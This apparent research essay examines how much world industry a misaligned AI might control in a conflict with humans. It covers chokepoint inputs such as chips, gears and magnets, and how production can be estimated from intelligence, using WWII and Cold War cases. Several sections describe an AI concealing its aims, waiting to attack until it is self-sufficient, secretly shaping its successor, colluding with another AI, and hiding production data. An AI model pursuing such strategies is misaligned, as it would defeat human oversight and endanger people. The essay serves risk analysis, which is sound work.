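Some plants already run for long periods with almost nobody inside. The Japanese company FANUC is the most relevant example because it makes robots. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant of 40,000 square metres where machines unload raw castings and other workpieces, cut and inspect them, and send finished robot parts by conveyor to the assembly factory next door. FANUC's lines can run unattended for up to 30 days, according to Industrial Automation India. People still do preventive maintenance, program the systems and supervise the robots.

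China has built many such "dark factories", so called because machines don't need the lights on. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026) describes a visit to a machine-tool works in Shenyang at ten at night, with hardly anyone in sight. Driverless carts brought parts to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms loaded them. Previously, one worker could look after two machines at most. This example matters more than a phone factory because machine tools are among the products a fast-growing economy would need most.

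The same reporters visited an iron-ore plant whose staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away. An AI could take over that job fairly easily, since it consists of watching screens and sending commands. The people who come to repair a mill when it breaks down would be harder to replace.

Car plants still need far more people. Zeekr, a Chinese electric car brand, makes over 300,000 cars a year with 1,700 workers, according to *We've been inside the Chinese EV factory where robots outnumber people*. Nissan's plant in Sunderland, England, makes about as many with more than 6,000. Zeekr's welding shop has ten robots for every person, and the people mostly monitor and maintain them. Workers also fit the cables that run through each car, a job that still needs people, according to the Wall Street Journal as quoted by MotorBiscuit.

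Automation works best in plants that make large numbers of the same thing. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) explains that a machining cell can make the same part for weeks unattended, but a change of product or a clamp that drifts out of position can stop it. Software that predicts breakdowns would help, but most companies have tried it only in pilot projects. In many plants the software only displays its predictions, so someone has to be there to read them and act.

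Zitz (2026) points out in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem* that as plants automate, they need fewer machine operators and more skilled technicians. A few hundred technicians could therefore stop a plant that once took thousands of strikers to shut down. But an AI would also have fewer people to keep on its side, and it could afford to pay them very well.

### An AI with only what it can buy

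An AI with no government or company behind it would start with very little industry. Suppose it had $10 billion to spend. American manufacturing has about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, and the United States does roughly a sixth of the world's manufacturing, so the world total may be around $30 trillion. The AI could buy about 0.03% of those buildings and equipment. Half the money would buy every humanoid robot that Counterpoint expects companies to ship in 2026, if each robot cost $100,000.

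Even 0.03% overstates the share the AI would effectively control at the start, which is close to zero. A business that size would buy its electricity, metal, chips and spare parts from other companies and operate under some government's laws. If people cut it off, production would end once its stocks ran out. A larger budget would make little difference unless the AI also had years to build its own suppliers.

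### Human factories under AI management

An AI that managed factories for their human owners could direct a much larger part of the world's industry. More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers already use AI, according to Wu and Hong, though much of this is for narrow tasks like spotting fires or saving electricity. If AI became a better manager than people, competition could push most companies to adopt it, and it might then direct half or more of the world's factories.

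Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, describe a stage in which AI directs human labour. An AI would advise each worker and use recordings from workers' cameras and microphones to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects. This wouldn't require better robots, so it could spread quickly if workers and regulators allowed it.

The evidence behind their tenfold rise in output is uneven. For the doubling from more productive workers, they cite American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, and studies within single firms, where the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The threefold gain from better organisation is based on top firms' lead over the average firm. The last doubling, from office workers moving into manual jobs, is a guess.

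The product is 12, which they round down to 10. But the first two factors overlap, because the top firms owe part of their lead to better workers. Many top firms also have better machines, which an AI could not provide just by giving advice. Binder's best plants beat the average by 50%. If AI direction produced the same gain, and running equipment day and night added roughly another 40%, output would slightly more than double. This estimate is better supported than tenfold, at least until companies can build more factories.

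The size of the gain from AI direction would matter a lot if workers stopped cooperating. If AI direction had raised output tenfold and nine out of ten workers walked out, the remaining tenth could in principle still make as much as the whole workforce did before. If it had only doubled output, they would make a fifth as much. Both figures are too high in practice, because a plant that lost its electricians would stop even if all its assemblers stayed. The people who left could also work for the human side, though after years of following an AI's instructions, few of them might have experience as managers.

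If all the workers left, only automated production would continue. Even if each of the world's 5 million industrial robots did the work of four people, robots would do about 6% of all factory work. An AI that directed half of all factories would keep at most 3% of world capacity. The real figure would be much lower, since most robots work on production lines where people do the steps before and after them. Within weeks, breakdowns and missing parts would bring it close to zero.

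### Zones under AI direction

In *AI 2027*, governments deliberately give AIs control of new industry in special economic zones. They agree to this because the American and Chinese AIs each tell their own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and company shares, and the AI instructs them in every detail of building the factories.

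The scenario doesn't give the zones' share of world industry, but their output of a million robots a month by the end of 2028 allows a rough estimate. If production climbed to that rate during the year, the zones would have made roughly 3 to 6 million robots by year's end. If each robot did the work of four people, the robots could do 4 to 7% of the world's factory work. An estimate based on investment is similar, though partly by luck, since $2 trillion would be about 6% of the value of the world's manufacturing buildings and equipment.

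The AI would effectively control less than that, perhaps 1 to 5%, because human workers would still do much of the construction and the zones would still depend on outside trade. But the share would grow quickly. If robot output doubled again over 2029, the zones would have more than 20 million robots by the end of that year, enough for about a fifth of the world's factory work. The zones would also need machines and materials for those robots, and getting them could take longer.

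These estimates count both countries' zones together because, in the scenario, the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against people. If they remained rivals, each would control only its own country's zones.

The production dates in *AI 2027* are very optimistic. Going from about 50,000 humanoids in 2026 to a rate of 12 million a year at the end of 2028 would require growth of more than 15x a year, several times faster than any wartime surge in aircraft. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million a year is plausible three years after a jump in demand, with people in charge. *AI 2027* has since said that 2027 was its single most likely year for very advanced AI at publication, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later. The order of events could still be right if everything happened several years later, with political consent first, then human labour under AI direction, then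 robots.

### A whole state's industry

An AI could start with the largest share of industry if a major government put it in charge of all the country's factories. China does roughly 30% of the world's manufacturing, about twice as much as the United States. It also leads in automation. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) counts 2,027,000 industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, after the number doubled within three years. That was 43% of the 4,664,000 robots worldwide reported in IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years*.

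A state has its own mines, power stations, police and army, and its people may keep working because they believe they are defending their country. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian governments would have an advantage at this stage, which could let a country lose the race to build advanced AI and still win the race to industrialise with it. A government that could order people and land into new industries might well move faster, although the idle factories of 2020 show that there are limits to what a government can achieve by giving orders.

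If the people of such a state kept cooperating, the starting share would be 15 to 30% of world capacity, depending on the country. But the government would have at least as much control as the AI. If the country's leaders and workers turned against the AI, it would keep only the industry its robots could keep running. In China, that would be less than 3% of world capacity, and the share would be falling.

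| Starting case | Share of world industry the AI directs | Share it would keep if people stopped cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only what it can buy | under 0.1% | close to zero |
| Manages factories that people own and staff | 50% or more | under 3%, then close to zero within weeks |
| Special zones, end of 2028 in *AI 2027* | 4 to 7% | perhaps 1 to 5% |
| Special zones a year later | about 20% | up to 20% if robots do nearly all the work |
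| A major state's whole industry | 15 to 30% | under 3% with today's robots |

The shares cover only factory work. Mines, building sites and transport would also have to keep running, so the right-hand column is more likely too high than too low. The zones could be more useful to an AI than a whole country's existing industry because new factories can be designed to run without people.

### Would an AI wait for people to build its industry?

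An AI that wanted to take power would have a strong reason to wait. While it waited, people would pay for its factories, supply the labour and defend the sites, and its share of industry would grow every year. Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky have made versions of this argument. Davidson and Hadshar note that many routes to an AI takeover involve control of new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could bring a takeover sooner.

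*AI 2027* gives the most detailed account of an AI waiting to attack. By December 2027 the AI in the scenario could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still "pull the plug", so it gains influence through ordinary politics instead. It doesn't attack until mid-2030, when robot factories have filled the zones and much of the ocean. Few people object to the expansion because the economy is booming and the AI appears trustworthy.

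The main difficulty with waiting is how long it takes. If demand for humanoid robots jumped at the end of 2027 and production grew as fast as Denain and Rivière consider plausible, the world would have made roughly 5 to 8 million of them by the end of 2030. On the same generous assumption that each robot does the work of four people, they could do 6 to 9% of the world's factory work. An AI that needed to do without people would have to wait well beyond 2030, but AI companies now replace their models every few months.

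Waiting therefore makes sense only for an AI that expects its successors to want the same things. In *AI 2027* the AI tries to ensure this by secretly designing the next model to serve its own interests. But researchers find evidence against it first, and a committee of company and government officials votes only 6 to 4 to keep using it. In the scenario's other ending, people slow down at this point and remain in control. Both endings start before any zones or robot armies exist, so even in this story people have a clear chance to act while they still control nearly all physical industry.

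People would probably have more than one chance to stop AI-run production. For years after AI took over the management of factories, workers could stop production by staying home, and owners and governments could cut off power and deliveries. It is much less certain that they would see a reason to do so in time, especially if the AI was making them rich. A country that feared falling behind a rival would also be reluctant to close its most productive factories on circumstantial evidence.

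The AI's starting share of industry depends partly on who begins the conflict. If people discover the danger and act first, the AI will probably have little industry of its own. An AI that expected to be replaced might also act early from a weak position. An AI free to choose when to act would start with a much larger share, but it would first have to go undetected through several generations of models. For a conflict in the next few years, the most reasonable assumption is a starting share below 1%, even if AI manages a large part of the world's factories by then.

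## Which inputs would an AI-run industry still need from human suppliers?

An AI that controlled less than 1% of world industry would have to buy almost everything it used. Most of these inputs would be easy to find, because thousands of companies make things like screws, cement and steel plate. The exceptions would be chokepoint inputs, the necessary parts and materials that come from few suppliers and are slow to replace.

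If suppliers cut off one of these inputs, the effect would depend on how long the industry could manage with what it had and how long it needed to make a substitute. A gas-fired power station stops soon after its gas supply does, so losing gas would quickly halt any production that relied on that power. Robots keep working until their gears wear out, so losing the supply of gears would delay growth but wouldn't immediately stop production.

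A stockpile buys time, but less of it for an industry that is growing. If a stock would last *M* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a continuous rate *g*, the stock lasts

ln(1 + *gM*) / *g*

years. For an industry that doubles every year, *g* is 0.69, and a one-year stock runs out after nine months. To keep doubling for three years, the industry would need ten years' worth at its starting rate of use.

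### Advanced chips

Robots would rely on data centres full of advanced chips for most of their computing. A handful of companies make such chips, above all TSMC in Taiwan. They print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML and its partners needed about two decades to turn early research into a machine for mass production, and a new chip plant usually takes two to four years to build and reach full production. An AI would already know that such a machine is possible, but it would probably still need many years to reproduce the whole supply chain.

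One reader of Binder's first part suggested that chips might be the main limit on growth. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, but the reader was not persuaded. The reader thought the answer depends on whether vastly higher spending can make such a complex industry grow fast enough, and that the limit might not appear until the fourth doubling. Another commenter thought that ultraviolet lithography, used for the most advanced chips, might be hard to expand quickly, but that production of older chips should be much easier to expand.

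Binder and the reader disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Binder's first calculation describes an economy that already has enough chip plants, whereas the reader was worried about how an economy would reach that point. Binder also doubts that chips would be the limit during the conversion, but his industry data are too coarse to settle it. Chip plants' small share of capital suggests that an economy could afford many more of them, but not that anyone could build them quickly.

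A rough count of chips favours Binder, at least for the first few years. By his figures, an eight-chip server can handle the mental work of 130 employees, or about 16 per chip. Replacing the world's 330 million manufacturing employees would take about 20 million chips, and companies already make millions of AI chips a year. If robots needed ten times as much computing, which is well within the plausible range, the total would be 200 million chips and the reader would probably be right.

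Older chips are a reasonable fallback. Nikon and Canon also sell machines that can print them, but these chips need more electricity and space to do the same work. In Binder's model, a tenfold rise in the cost of both robots and computing added seven months to the doubling time, so the same rise for computing alone would add less. If all new supplies stopped, existing chips would still run for several years, but the AI would have a fixed number of digital workers during that time. That would hurt a growing industry much more than a stable one.

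### Gears for robot joints

An electric motor spins fast but with little force. A precision gear, or reducer, sits between the motor and the robot's joint and trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy arm. Denain and Rivière compared world output of the three main types of reducer with the number a fairly simple humanoid needs.

| Type of gear | Typical joint | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
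| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planetary | Thigh | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbow | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrist | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Present gear output would therefore support about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times as many as companies made in 2025. That assumes humanoid makers get every gear. Industrial robot arms use the same types of gear, so the AI would have to give up some robot arms to get more humanoids.

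Japanese companies such as Nabtesco and Harmonic Drive Systems have long led this market, but Chinese rivals are expanding fast and accept lower profits. Current plans would double gear output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a jump in demand, because gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and don't need clean rooms. That increase would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Over three years, it would mean output growing 2.2x to 3.1x a year, about as fast as American fighter production grew in the Second World War.

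Other parts would run short soon afterwards. Current output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders is enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws for 1.5 million, and servo motors for 4.5 million. These estimates are probably low because manufacturers publish little data. To build 5 million humanoids a year, robot makers would still need several suppliers to expand at once.

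The number of gears a robot needs depends heavily on the design of its hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like this could triple the number of gears per robot. If all the extra gears were strain wave gears, current output would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year. But many factory jobs don't need fingers. The robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers, and a robot on wheels needs no leg gears. An AI that controlled good machine shops could probably make its own gears within a year or two, so a gear embargo would cause a delay.

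### Rare-earth magnets

Most compact, powerful motors contain magnets made of iron, boron and the rare-earth metal neodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to help them withstand heat. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% and made 94% of the permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency. In 2005 it made only about half of the magnets.

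The rare-earth industry is small. *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses et al., 2026) puts the 2024 market at about $6 billion for rare-earth oxides and $25 billion for magnets. The metals are so alike chemically that separating them takes hundreds of steps. Bogmans and colleagues consider separation and refining the hardest stages to replace, because the United States, Japan and Europe already have some magnet makers. The IEA thinks magnet production is the main bottleneck, because companies outside China plan to add far less capacity for it than for mining or refining. An AI cut off from China would need separation and refining plants as well as magnet factories.

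Replacement has been slow. New refining projects in the United States and Malaysia reduced China's share from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and it could fall to 70% by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Specialised equipment is part of the reason. Only one company outside China supplies the machines for an important step in strengthening magnets, and the IEA reports that its machines cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones. But this is a peacetime pace, set by investors who fear cheap Chinese supplies will ruin them. A government or an AI that didn't need to make a profit could go faster.

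### China's export controls as a test of denial

China has used its position several times since 2025, which gives some evidence of what happens when a dominant supplier holds back.

| Date | Measure | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them | In force |
| 9 October 2025 | Licences for five more elements, and for foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | Paused until 10 January 2027 |
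| January 2026 | Tighter limits on exports to Japan of goods with military uses | Trade still depressed in August 2026 |

The April controls quickly reduced supply. Chinese magnet exports fell by 51% from March to April, and officials approved only about a quarter of car suppliers' licence applications, according to Batteries International's *EV production facing dead end as China tightens rare earths grip* (2025). Trivium China's *Export controls drive China’s REE magnet exports to five-year low* (2025) reports that exports fell to 1,238 tonnes in May, 74% less than a year earlier. According to Adamas Intelligence, the United States received 46 tonnes that month, 93% below the previous year's monthly average, and Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a time because a supplier had run short of magnets. Fortune (2025) reports that the shortage shut several suppliers' production lines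 and plants in Europe and that Suzuki stopped making some models in Japan.

Then China granted more licences and exports recovered. Aguilar, Darracq Pariès and colleagues judge in *Global implications of export controls on rare earths* that the 2025 controls were too brief to affect whole economies. But in mid-2026 dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

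China paused the October measures for a year after a summit with the United States, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The April licences still apply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, a 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban on sales to the American military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

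Trade has not returned to normal. In August 2026 the United States received 512 tonnes of Chinese magnets, 13% less than a year before, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). If each humanoid robot contained 3 kilograms of magnets, that would be enough for about 170,000, compared with 15,000 from the May 2025 shipments. Magnet exports to Japan were down 17% in August, and exports of unwrought tungsten were down 95% (China Economic Review, *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue*, 2026).

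China has also been selective about what it withholds. Silverado (2026) found that China's exports of controlled rare-earth metals and compounds in January and February 2026 were less than a third of their level in the same months of 2024 and 2025, while it kept exporting finished magnets. Customers could keep their car plants open but would struggle to start their own magnet plants. Human suppliers could likewise sell an AI-run industry finished robots or motors but refuse to sell it the materials and machines to make them.

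Bogmans and colleagues modelled a longer cut, a lasting 80% fall in rare-earth supplies. In the first year, American GDP falls by 1.5% and car output by 9%. Beyond five years, the average loss across six countries is close to zero. The difference comes almost entirely from an assumption about how easily manufacturers can replace rare earths with other inputs, so the long-run result depends on that assumption being right. Aguilar and colleagues looked at a partial cut lasting 18 months and found American losses of 0.3 to 0.6% of output, or about 2% under a near-total ban.

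The IEA's much more alarming estimate is that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk if the October controls took full effect. That is the value of the goods that depend on rare earths. Bogmans and colleagues argue that such measures probably overstate losses, because they assume manufacturers find no substitutes and lose all the exposed production. Their own figures are more believable for a country, but most of a country's economy is services. An industry made up of robots and machinery would suffer more than the average, perhaps as much as the car makers or worse.

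A human coalition at war with an AI would also have less reason than a country using export controls to stop short of a complete ban. Aguilar and colleagues think China avoids a complete ban partly because it would push customers to find substitutes and weaken China's hold over them. The coalition would still have to stop resale, which kept Chinese parts flowing to Ukraine's drone makers despite China's export controls.

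### Building a substitute: American rubber, 1941 to 1945

In early 1942 Japan conquered the plantations that had supplied about 90% of America's natural rubber. The United States had roughly a year's supply in stock and almost no synthetic rubber industry, but its synthetic rubber output then grew.

| Year | Synthetic rubber, tons | Growth multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1941 | about 8,000 | |
| 1942 | about 22,000 | 2.8x |
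| 1943 | about 230,000 | 10x |
| 1944 | about 760,000 | 3.3x |
| 1945 | about 820,000 | 1.1x |

Synthetic rubber output grew about 95-fold from 1941 to 1944, or 4.6x a year, which is close to Denain and Rivière's 4.65x. By 1944 the country made about as much synthetic rubber as the natural rubber it had used in 1941. Denain and Rivière stress that even with huge government spending, the industry took four years to build from near zero.

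The stockpile alone would not have lasted until the new plants opened, so the government rationed tyres and petrol, imposed a speed limit of 35 miles an hour to save rubber, and collected scrap. It was also lucky that German chemists had developed a suitable synthetic rubber before the war and that American companies already knew the process. Without that knowledge, the delay could have been much longer. An AI short of magnets would be in a similar position, because the methods are known and the equipment is scarce. Rubber is a less encouraging precedent for the most advanced chips, because the main difficulty there is making the equipment.

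### Machine tools and bearings

Machine tools cut and shape metal, including the parts of other machine tools. China, Germany and Japan make most of them, and German and Japanese companies are strongest in the most precise kinds. FANUC and Siemens supply many of the electronic controllers. An AI that already had a large, varied collection of machine tools could probably expand it without buying more, because the tools can make most of what the expansion requires. An AI that had only a robot assembly plant would need to buy machine tools first.

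The cutting edges are a more immediate weakness. Many are made of tungsten carbide, which wears out in use, and China mines about four fifths of the world's tungsten. By July 2026, China had exported no tungsten carbide to Japan for six months in a row, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. Machine shops can recycle worn tools or go back to hard steel ones, which cut more slowly, so here too a shortage would reduce output before stopping it.

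Nearly every machine with moving parts also needs bearings. Denain and Rivière don't expect these to limit robot production, because the world makes tens of billions a year. But in 1943, American planners saw Germany's bearing plants as an ideal target. About half of the country's bearings came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt, and German factories could not make tanks or aircraft without them.

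American bombers attacked on 17 August 1943, and by September output at Schweinfurt was down to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October did more severe damage but cost about 60 bombers, and the Americans did not return for four months. After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey went through the industry's records and questioned German officials. It found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production, for several reasons:

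- German manufacturers had substantial stocks of bearings.
- The bombs damaged buildings much more than the machines inside them.
- An official with sweeping powers to take workers and materials spread production across other sites.
- Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing.

By the autumn of 1944 production was back to its earlier level. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, later wrote that continued attacks on the whole bearing industry would have brought arms production to a standstill within four months. His claim and the survey's findings both suggest that the four-month pause let Germany recover. But he had reasons to dramatise the danger he had overcome, and his estimate of four months looks too short given the survey's evidence about stocks and redesign.

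An AI with its own factories could respond to a shortage as Germany did, and perhaps redesign its equipment faster. But it would have trouble if it had designed its factories to run without spare stock. Car makers do this, which is partly why a few months of reduced magnet exports stopped some car plants in 2025.

### Electricity equipment and fuel

Human suppliers could cut off electricity faster than any other input. A factory that draws power from the public grid stops within seconds of an outage, unless it has batteries or generators, and generators need fuel.

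To produce its own power on a large scale, an AI would need equipment such as gas turbines and large transformers, which buyers often wait years to get. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. Much of the wait is due to manufacturers' reluctance to build factories for a boom that might end, a risk that wouldn't deter an AI preparing for a conflict. But turbine blades are hard to make because they have to survive extreme heat, so a new producer would need time to learn.

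Fuel supplies can fail suddenly, as they did in 2026 when conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz. IEA member countries responded in March with their largest ever release of oil stocks. The closure also affected non-energy materials. About half of the world's seaborne sulphur trade passes through the strait, and refiners need sulphuric acid made from sulphur to process copper, nickel and rare earths. In May China curbed its acid exports, and acid became the largest cost in producing some minerals. An AI-run industry that had secured its copper ore might still have lacked the acid to refine it.

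Nuclear power stations are less vulnerable in the short term because they usually refuel only every 18 months or two years. But refuelling depends on another concentrated supply chain. According to the IEA, the top three countries mine almost three quarters of the world's uranium and have about 70% of the capacity to convert and enrich it.

Solar panels need no fuel. China makes most of them, but once an AI had installed them, with batteries for the night, suppliers could no longer switch them off remotely. An AI that expected a conflict would therefore have a strong reason to choose solar power even if gas were cheaper.

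### How much time a shortage would cost

These rough estimates assume that human suppliers cut off an AI that already has substantial factories and all published technical knowledge. They leave out attacks on the factories.

| Input | How long existing industry could run without new supplies | Time to establish a replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity from the grid | Seconds, or days with backup | 1 to 2 years |
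| Gas and oil | Days to months | 1 to 3 years, by switching to solar power |
| Cutting tools | Weeks to months | Under a year, with slower tools |
| Precision gears | Several years | 1 to 2 years |
| Rare-earth magnets | Several years | 2 to 4 years, or less with heavier motors |
| Advanced chips | About 5 years | 10 years or more, or 2 to 4 with older chips |

Only shortages of the first three inputs would stop production soon, and a well-prepared AI could deal with them in advance. Shortages of the others would stop growth before they stopped production. Even a delay in growth could decide a war, because an industry that would otherwise double every year but loses two years of growth would have only a quarter of the capacity it would have had at any later date.

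Materials that industry uses in small amounts are cheap to stockpile. The IEA estimates that a year's supply of the rare earths and magnets that other countries buy from China would cost about $200 million a year to hold. An AI with a few billion dollars could buy several years' worth for a small industry. It could not stockpile advanced chips in the same way, because they are expensive and newer designs soon make them obsolete.

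Substitutes usually make machines worse. Motors without rare-earth magnets are heavier, which matters little in a conveyor but a lot in a robot's forearm. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan worked with its manufacturers to reduce demand for rare earths by 30%, so manufacturers can save some rare earths by using less in each magnet. Bogmans and colleagues note that magnet makers currently have no substitute for dysprosium. A robot that worked more slowly and kept its motors cooler might not need dysprosium at all.

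An AI could work on several replacements at once, and the slowest would then set the delay. But magnet plants, gear factories and power stations would all need machine tools and construction robots, and a small industry would not have enough for all of them. An AI with only a few robot factories would therefore almost completely stop producing if human suppliers cut it off. No country makes everything on the list for itself today, but an AI that ran a large country's industry, with its own mines and machine shops, would mostly face delays, provided enough people or robots stayed at work.

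People could lose this advantage without any fighting. If AI-run factories came to make most of the world's gears, magnets or chips because they could make them more cheaply, the human side would need substitutes, rather than the AI side.

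## How well can one side estimate the other's production?

Factories take months to build or convert, so people could start a production surge in time only if they noticed an AI-run industry growing well before they needed the weapons. A 1948 article from the U.S. Naval Institute raised the same concern, arguing that the United States would have no time to mobilise once another war began and would need to know every other country's economic capacity for war in advance.

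Governments have often been bad at estimating a rival's production. In the 1940s and 1950s they repeatedly misjudged a rival's arms output by a factor of five or more, although one small group of analysts often came within 10%.

### The German tank problem

In early 1943, American analysts at the London embassy began to estimate German arms production from the markings on captured equipment. A simplified version of their task is now a standard exercise in statistics. An army numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, its enemy captures a few of them, and the student must estimate from their numbers how many tanks the army has.

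If *m* is the highest serial number seen and *k* is the number of tanks captured, the best estimate of the total *N* is

*N* = *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

With five captured tanks, the highest of them numbered 60, the estimate is 60 + 12 − 1 = 71.

The formula adds the average gap to the highest captured number. Tanks 1 to 60 include 55 that the enemy hasn't captured. These fall into five gaps, one below each captured number, with an average of 11 tanks in each. If the captures are random, the gap above number 60 should on average be as large as the others, which gives an estimate of 60 + 11 = 71 tanks.

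A guess of 60 could never be too high and would usually be too low. The formula is right on average, but an estimate from five tanks is still very uncertain. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) explains a version that gives a probability for every possible total. If all totals seemed equally likely beforehand, there is about a 12% chance that the army in this example has more than 100 tanks. Capturing ten tanks instead of five would roughly halve the typical error.

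The formula assumes that the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps, and that every tank is equally likely to be captured. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) extends it to a series whose first number is unknown by adding the average gap to both ends of the observed range. If the five numbers ran from 10 to 60, the range would cover 51 tanks, with an average of 11.5 unseen tanks in each of the four gaps, and the estimate would be 51 + 2 × 11.5 = 74.

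Both versions estimate how many tanks the army has built so far. To find the rate of production, an analyst also needs to know when the factories built them.

### How the analysts counted real tanks

*An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how the embassy's analysts started with markings from about 2,000 tyres, many of them from aircraft shot down over Britain. Each tyre had a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year it was made. Some of the codes were easy to break. For example, Phoenix, a company in Hamburg, used the letters of FONIX HAMBURG for the twelve months.

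Once the analysts could date the tyres, they could see how far each company's serial numbers had advanced in a month. They put German output at 175,500 tyres a month in early 1943, while other Allied estimates ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million. German records later showed that output averaged 186,100 a month that year.

Tank production was harder to estimate because makers used chassis numbers in blocks of 100 and often left the end of a block unused when the design changed. The analysts noticed that low numbers within a block turned up more often than high ones, and used the difference to estimate how many numbers the makers had skipped. Gearbox numbers ran in an unbroken series, so one or two new tanks were enough to update the figures.

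Ruggles and Brodie compare the results with German records for three months.

| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Conventional Allied intelligence | German records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The conventional estimates were 4.5 to 8 times too high. Analysts had extrapolated from prewar figures, or worked out how much equipment the German army ought to have had. Reports from agents and prisoners contradicted each other so much that an analyst could find support for almost any number. Germany's quick victories in Poland and France made very high numbers seem reasonable, so analysts chose those.

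But even the serial numbers gave a poor estimate of growth. According to German records, monthly tank output rose 2.2x from June 1940 to June 1941, a doubling time of ten months. The serial-number estimates imply 1.4x, a doubling time of nearly two years. Growth is calculated by dividing the later estimate by the earlier one, so overestimating the first by 39% and underestimating the second by 10% made growth look much slower than it was. In a production race, analysts would need more accurate counts to estimate how fast an AI-run industry was growing than to estimate its rough size.

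The analysts' most impressive result came from two Panther tanks. Each had 48 rubber tyres on its wheels, and each tyre carried the number of the mould that had shaped it. The analysts used the gaps between these numbers to estimate how many moulds the tyre companies had, and British manufacturers told them how many tyres a mould could make. The analysts concluded that Germany could build about 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The true figure was 276.

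That method measures capacity, so it works only when factories are running close to their limit. A similar inference failed for the V-1 flying bomb. Analysts estimated from serial numbers on its parts that Germany had made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but it had probably completed no more than 6,000. Parts makers had kept to schedule while a shortage of sheet metal held up final assembly. The analysts saw that their estimate didn't match the number of bombs being launched, but they couldn't explain why until after the war.

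They also underestimated production of some weapons. Their figures for assault guns were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943, mainly because the teams examining captured equipment paid more attention to tanks. Ruggles and Brodie recall that one collector was known for favoring Panther tanks.

This method would probably be less useful against an AI. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) notes that armed forces now take measures to make serial numbers less informative. An AI could give every part a random code and keep the key in a database. A more basic problem is that an AI-run industry growing as fast as possible would put its output into new factories, so there would be few weapons to capture.

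### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to deploy intercontinental missiles quickly, according to a paper in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

| Date of estimate | What it covered | Missiles or launchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 1957 | Possible force by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
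| February 1960 | Probable force in mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| September 1961 | Force at that time | 10 to 25 |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed only two of these missiles by the end of 1960 and never had more of them than the United States during the supposed gap.

American analysts knew a good deal about the missile itself because they could monitor test flights, but they had almost no evidence about how many the Soviet Union was making. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the CIA's national estimates, wrote that the agencies would have preferred not to give numbers. They provided estimates because the missile was so important to American defence planning.

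American analysts estimated what Soviet industry could do and assumed a large, steady build-up of missiles. They reasoned, correctly, that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not prove there were none. But the Soviet government had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and came closer to the truth about these missiles, which suggests that American assumptions caused much of the error.

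The numbers also became more alarming in public debate. Until January 1960, the official figures were for how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, but politicians compared them with how many the United States planned to deploy. The US Air Force consistently gave the highest estimates and had the most to gain from them. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, added to the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

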